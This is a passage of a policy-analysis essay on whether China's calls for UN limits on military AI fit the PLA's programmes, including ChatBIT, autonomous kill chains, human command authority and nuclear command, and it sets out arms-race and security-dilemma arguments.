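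The agreement Bessent described goes further than the 2024 statement because it also covers conventional war. But "major" could exclude a single drone strike, and his television interview is a weaker basis than a joint text. The Chinese account seems compatible with his description. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi asked for the two countries to keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology.

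Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen, promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but setting no date and making no arms-control commitments (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

### How He Lei's call compares

He Lei's call for the UN to restrict AI in warfare matches China's official policy that the UN should make the rules. He may want stricter rules than that policy does, depending on which Chinese verb he used. The title of China's 2021 position paper uses the milder 规范 (regulate). If He Lei used the same word, he was repeating the official line, and "restrict" is too strong a translation. If he said 限制 (restrict), he went further than China's general principles, but not further than its proposed ban on unacceptable weapons.

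In another respect He Lei asked for less than the government does. The 2023 initiative calls for prudence in research and development, while his reported call concerns only the application of AI. China had made a similar distinction in April 2018, when its delegation told the CCW's experts that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them.

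## Whether China's military programme fits its calls for restraint

He Lei's call for UN limits might suggest that Beijing wants to reduce the risks of military AI. Cheung, writing in November 2024 for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, concluded that "the opposite is true", because China is using AI, some of it Western, to strengthen its forces. That conclusion follows only if a country that wants limits on a technology would not also develop it, and much of the dispute is about whether that is so.

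### ChatBIT

Cheung's main example is ChatBIT, a language model that researchers at the AMS, He Lei's old institution, described in a Chinese defence journal in 2024. They started from Llama-13B, which the American company Meta had released for research in early 2023, and adapted it to analyse intelligence from public sources and answer questions about military subjects. They did this even though Meta's licence forbade military use.

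The researchers tested ChatBIT against Vicuna-13B, another model built on Llama-13B, using BLEU and ROUGE, two automatic scores that compare a model's answer with a reference text. BLEU measures how much of the answer's wording appears in the reference, and ROUGE mainly measures how much of the reference's wording appears in the answer. ChatBIT scored higher on both. In the sample answers the researchers gave, ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna got the laboratory wrong. ChatBIT also explained more fully a Chinese measure of how much a weapon adds to combat power.

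The results suggest that extra training on military text helps a small model produce text about military subjects, but they show little about whether an officer could rely on it. Word overlap is a poor measure of truth because a false sentence, such as "the laboratory does not study drones", can share nearly all its words with the correct one. The AMS researchers thought ChatBIT was ready for military question-answering and operational support, but Cheung does not name a unit that used it.

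ChatBIT is also a weak example of hypocrisy. It does not select or attack targets, so neither China's proposed ban on unacceptable weapons nor the much broader ban the ICRC wants would cover it. It conflicts with He Lei's call only if he wanted to restrict every military use of AI.

Cheung has a better example from AVIC, a large state-owned aviation company. Its researchers ran a simulation in which a Llama model chose settings for jamming enemy radar while other AI agents adjusted tactics from moment to moment. The combination raised their measure of success by about 25 to 31 percent. Even as a simulation, this is much closer to combat than a chatbot is.

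The worry about American technology matters less now. Yuan's *China and AI-Military Integration* (2026) lists robot dogs that run on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, among the PLA's newer projects.

### The programme since 2024

On 30 July 2026 Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership, that the PLA should "gradually build an intelligent military system" and make more use of unmanned technology. Varma (2026), in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*, adds that Xi called combat capability the ultimate test of modernisation. The instruction shows that military AI has support at the top, but it continued an existing policy, as Xi had asked for faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces" in 2022. An "intelligent military system" could include warehouse software as well as armed drones, so the phrase gives little indication of which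 weapons China will build.

Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from PLA journals and newspapers for RAND, an American research organisation. Their report, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, found that the PLA mainly wants AI to speed up its kill chains, the steps from finding a target to striking it. Chinese researchers are working on software that spots and tracks targets, guides missiles and predicts what an enemy drone will do next. In a January 2025 newspaper article, two writers from an air defence brigade imagined a system that matches targets to weapons, assigns the strikes itself and completes the kill chain "autonomously".

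It is much harder to tell how much of this exists. Army, navy and air force units report using AI to manage warehouses. A July 2026 article in the PLA's newspaper describes a unit's workshop upgrading the algorithms of its "digital staff officer", so planning software has reached at least some units. But in PLA publications, Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of faster combat decisions and cooperating drones. They do cite a January 2026 state television report on tests in which one operator could control more than 200 drones. They also warn that journal articles may not reflect what units do, and they could read only the abstracts of some articles.

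The drone test shows why the definition of human control matters. An operator who spent ten seconds on each of 200 drones would need more than half an hour to check them all. In a battle, that person could realistically set the swarm's task and call it off, but not approve each target. China's position at the UN seems to allow this level of control.

### Why the PLA wants commanders in charge

PLA writers also increasingly insist that AI must not replace commanders. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles from PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper. The number of articles that explicitly gave a human commander final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Overall coverage of AI grew not quite as fast, from 967 articles to 2,513. A PLA Daily article of 3 December 2026 also argues that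 human wisdom is irreplaceable because people judge values and bear ultimate responsibility.

Lim's keyword search counts a stock phrase the same as a careful argument, and PLA Daily prints nothing without official approval. Lim therefore treats the numbers as evidence of "institutional commitment", not of sincerity. That seems right, but the newspaper is written in Chinese and largely for Chinese soldiers. If the message about human control were meant only for foreign diplomats, the PLA would have little reason to repeat it to its own officers 153 times in a year.

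The PLA also has practical reasons to keep people in charge, which don't depend on any interest in ethics or arms control. According to Wang and colleagues, Chinese military writers worry that an enemy could deceive AI systems with fake signals, maps and videos, that language models invent facts, and that officers who rely on software will overlook whatever it leaves out. Military researchers also complain that they have too little real-world data for training AI.

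These reasons make the commitment more believable, but they might not last. If the machines became reliable, most of the practical case for human control would disappear, leaving only the argument about responsibility.

The need for speed favours giving AI a larger role in command. PLA Daily (2021) claimed that the time from observing a target to acting on it had fallen from about three days in the 1991 Gulf War to ten minutes in Iraq in 2003, and to almost nothing for the armed drones in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. It concluded that decisions based only on a commander's experience now look dull and slow. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, found that Chinese theorists expected AI and officers to share command decisions, each making up for the other's weaknesses, which would make AI more than an assistant.

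Xi's purges may add to the pressure. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the PLA's top general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its joint staff. CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* counts more than 100 senior officers who have lost their posts or disappeared since 2022. Lim argues that Xi distrusts these commanders and hopes machines will compensate for them. That inference about Xi's motives could be wrong, but inexperienced commanders are probably more likely to approve whatever the software recommends, whatever his motives are. The PLA could then formally keep its promise of human authority while human judgement counted for less and less.

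### AI in nuclear command

Yuan found that information on how far China has integrated AI into its nuclear forces is "hard to come by", though the PLA clearly follows what other nuclear powers are doing.

Chinese analysts mostly advise caution. Their trust in AI is fairly low, and they want humans to stay central because algorithms make errors that nobody can predict or explain. They also fear that shorter decision times will lead to miscalculation, and that corrupted data could cause a country to escalate by accident. These views fit the Xi-Biden statement on human control of nuclear weapons. But the analysts who publish may not be the people who design the warning systems, so their caution is only weak evidence of what China has built.

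China also has a strong incentive to use more AI in its nuclear forces. Its nuclear deterrent depends on enough missiles surviving a first strike to hit back. Chinese analysts fear that American AI will get better at finding mobile launchers and submarines, which could make those missiles vulnerable. China could hide its launchers better or build more of them, but it could also use AI to detect an attack sooner and fire before its missiles were lost. That would add the risk of launching on a false alarm, which the Xi-Biden statement does not address.

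### Arming while asking for limits

China's military build-up does not by itself show that it opposes limits, because a country in an arms race can sincerely ask for a treaty while it continues to arm. PLA Daily (2020) described military AI as a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries may both prefer a world in which neither builds risky AI weapons to one in which both do, but each still has a reason to build them. If the other side builds, it must keep up, and if the other side holds back, it can get ahead. So both build, even though both would be better off with a limit that bound them equally.

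The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1972, when they agreed to limit their missile defences and long-range missile launchers while both went on improving their nuclear forces. The limits were useful even though both still wanted nuclear weapons, because they specified what each side could have, and each could check much of this by satellite.

But the comparison has limits. Washington and Moscow negotiated seriously after the Cuban missile crisis frightened them both, and Yuan points out that China and the United States have had no comparable experience. Another difference is that satellites cannot inspect AI software.

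In a security dilemma, fear can drive two states to build up their militaries even when neither wants an advantage, because each sees the other's precautions as threats. Both end up less safe. Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, published by a Tsinghua University research centre, applies this idea to AI. There is no binding treaty on AI and no authority that could protect either the United States or China. Washington restricts technology exports to China in the name of national security, and Beijing sees this as an attempt to hold back its development, which gives each government more reason to distrust the other.

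Xiao wants the two countries to define clear red lines, keep official channels open during crises and start with technical discussions of which risks matter most. These are sensible steps, but Xiao's account is somewhat one-sided, since most of its examples are American policies and it says little about what the PLA is building or why that might alarm others.

Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications*, thinks that describing the rivalry as a security dilemma understates both governments' ambitions. Each is defending the status quo but also hopes that AI will change the balance in its favour. If so, reassurance alone will not be enough. A government that is only afraid should welcome an equal limit that it can verify, while one that wants to get ahead will prefer limits that mostly bind its rival.

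### Insincerity, inconsistency and vagueness

Cheung's criticism could mean any of three things, each of which would need different evidence: that China does not want the limits it asks for, that its military programme breaks its stated principles, or that its proposals are too vague to constrain anyone.

The evidence so far does not establish that He Lei or the Chinese government is insincere in calling for restraint. He Lei is retired and does not control the PLA's programme, so ChatBIT is not evidence of whether he meant what he said. The case against the government is stronger. China has declined to endorse recent REAIM declarations, and analysts Yuan cites think Beijing wants to keep as much flexibility as possible. Wang and colleagues also found little discussion of escalation or uncontrolled AI in the PLA publications they reviewed, although a military worried about those risks would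 probably discuss them.

They cannot tell why, but the PLA may discuss such subjects in classified journals or leave them to civilian experts. Their review also begins in January 2024, and PLA writers had raised these dangers before then. The 2020 article on the prisoner's dilemma warned that human supervision might weaken or disappear, and that shorter decision times would tempt countries to strike first. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, found that in 2023 PLA Daily acknowledged risks including unintended escalation and loss of human control.

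The charge of insincerity would be much stronger if China blocked a treaty that matched its own 2022 proposal, or if it built a weapon it had called unacceptable. The charge would be weaker if China accepted a verifiable limit on something the PLA wanted.

There is more evidence that the programme conflicts with China's principles, at least the broad ones. China tells the UN that countries should not seek absolute military advantage through AI. Yet Wang and colleagues quote Fu Wanjuan, a professor at a PLA university, who says the PLA's AI strategy aims for "a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries". That sounds like seeking a decisive advantage. However, one professor does not set policy, and the government could reply that a generational gap is not "absolute".

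No public evidence shows that China has acted against its narrower proposal to ban unacceptable weapons. A system that completes the kill chain autonomously would raise doubts about human control, but it might still comply with the proposal if an operator could stop it. Detailed public rules for the PLA would be good evidence against the charge of inconsistency. The United States has a directive that requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before they are developed and fielded. Qi cites China's position papers and diplomatic initiatives, but no comparable order to the PLA.

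The best-supported charge against China's principles is that they are vague, which is also why inconsistency is so hard to prove. The government has not defined how much human control is enough or when an advantage becomes absolute, so the PLA could pursue nearly everything in the RAND review without clearly breaking those principles. American calls for "appropriate" human judgement are similarly vague.

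More specific proposals would count against this charge. According to Yuan, Beijing has called for agreements that would forbid AI-enabled weapons from attacking another country's strategic assets. Such a ban would clearly serve China by protecting its smaller nuclear arsenal, but it would also restrict what the PLA could do to American forces. To make the ban a real constraint, China would have to list the protected assets and explain how each side could verify compliance. Qi suggests a more modest step, a channel through which the two militaries could quickly check whether an AI malfunction is real or faked and how far it has spread. Neither side would have to give up a weapon, and each would find out in the first incident whether the other used the channel.
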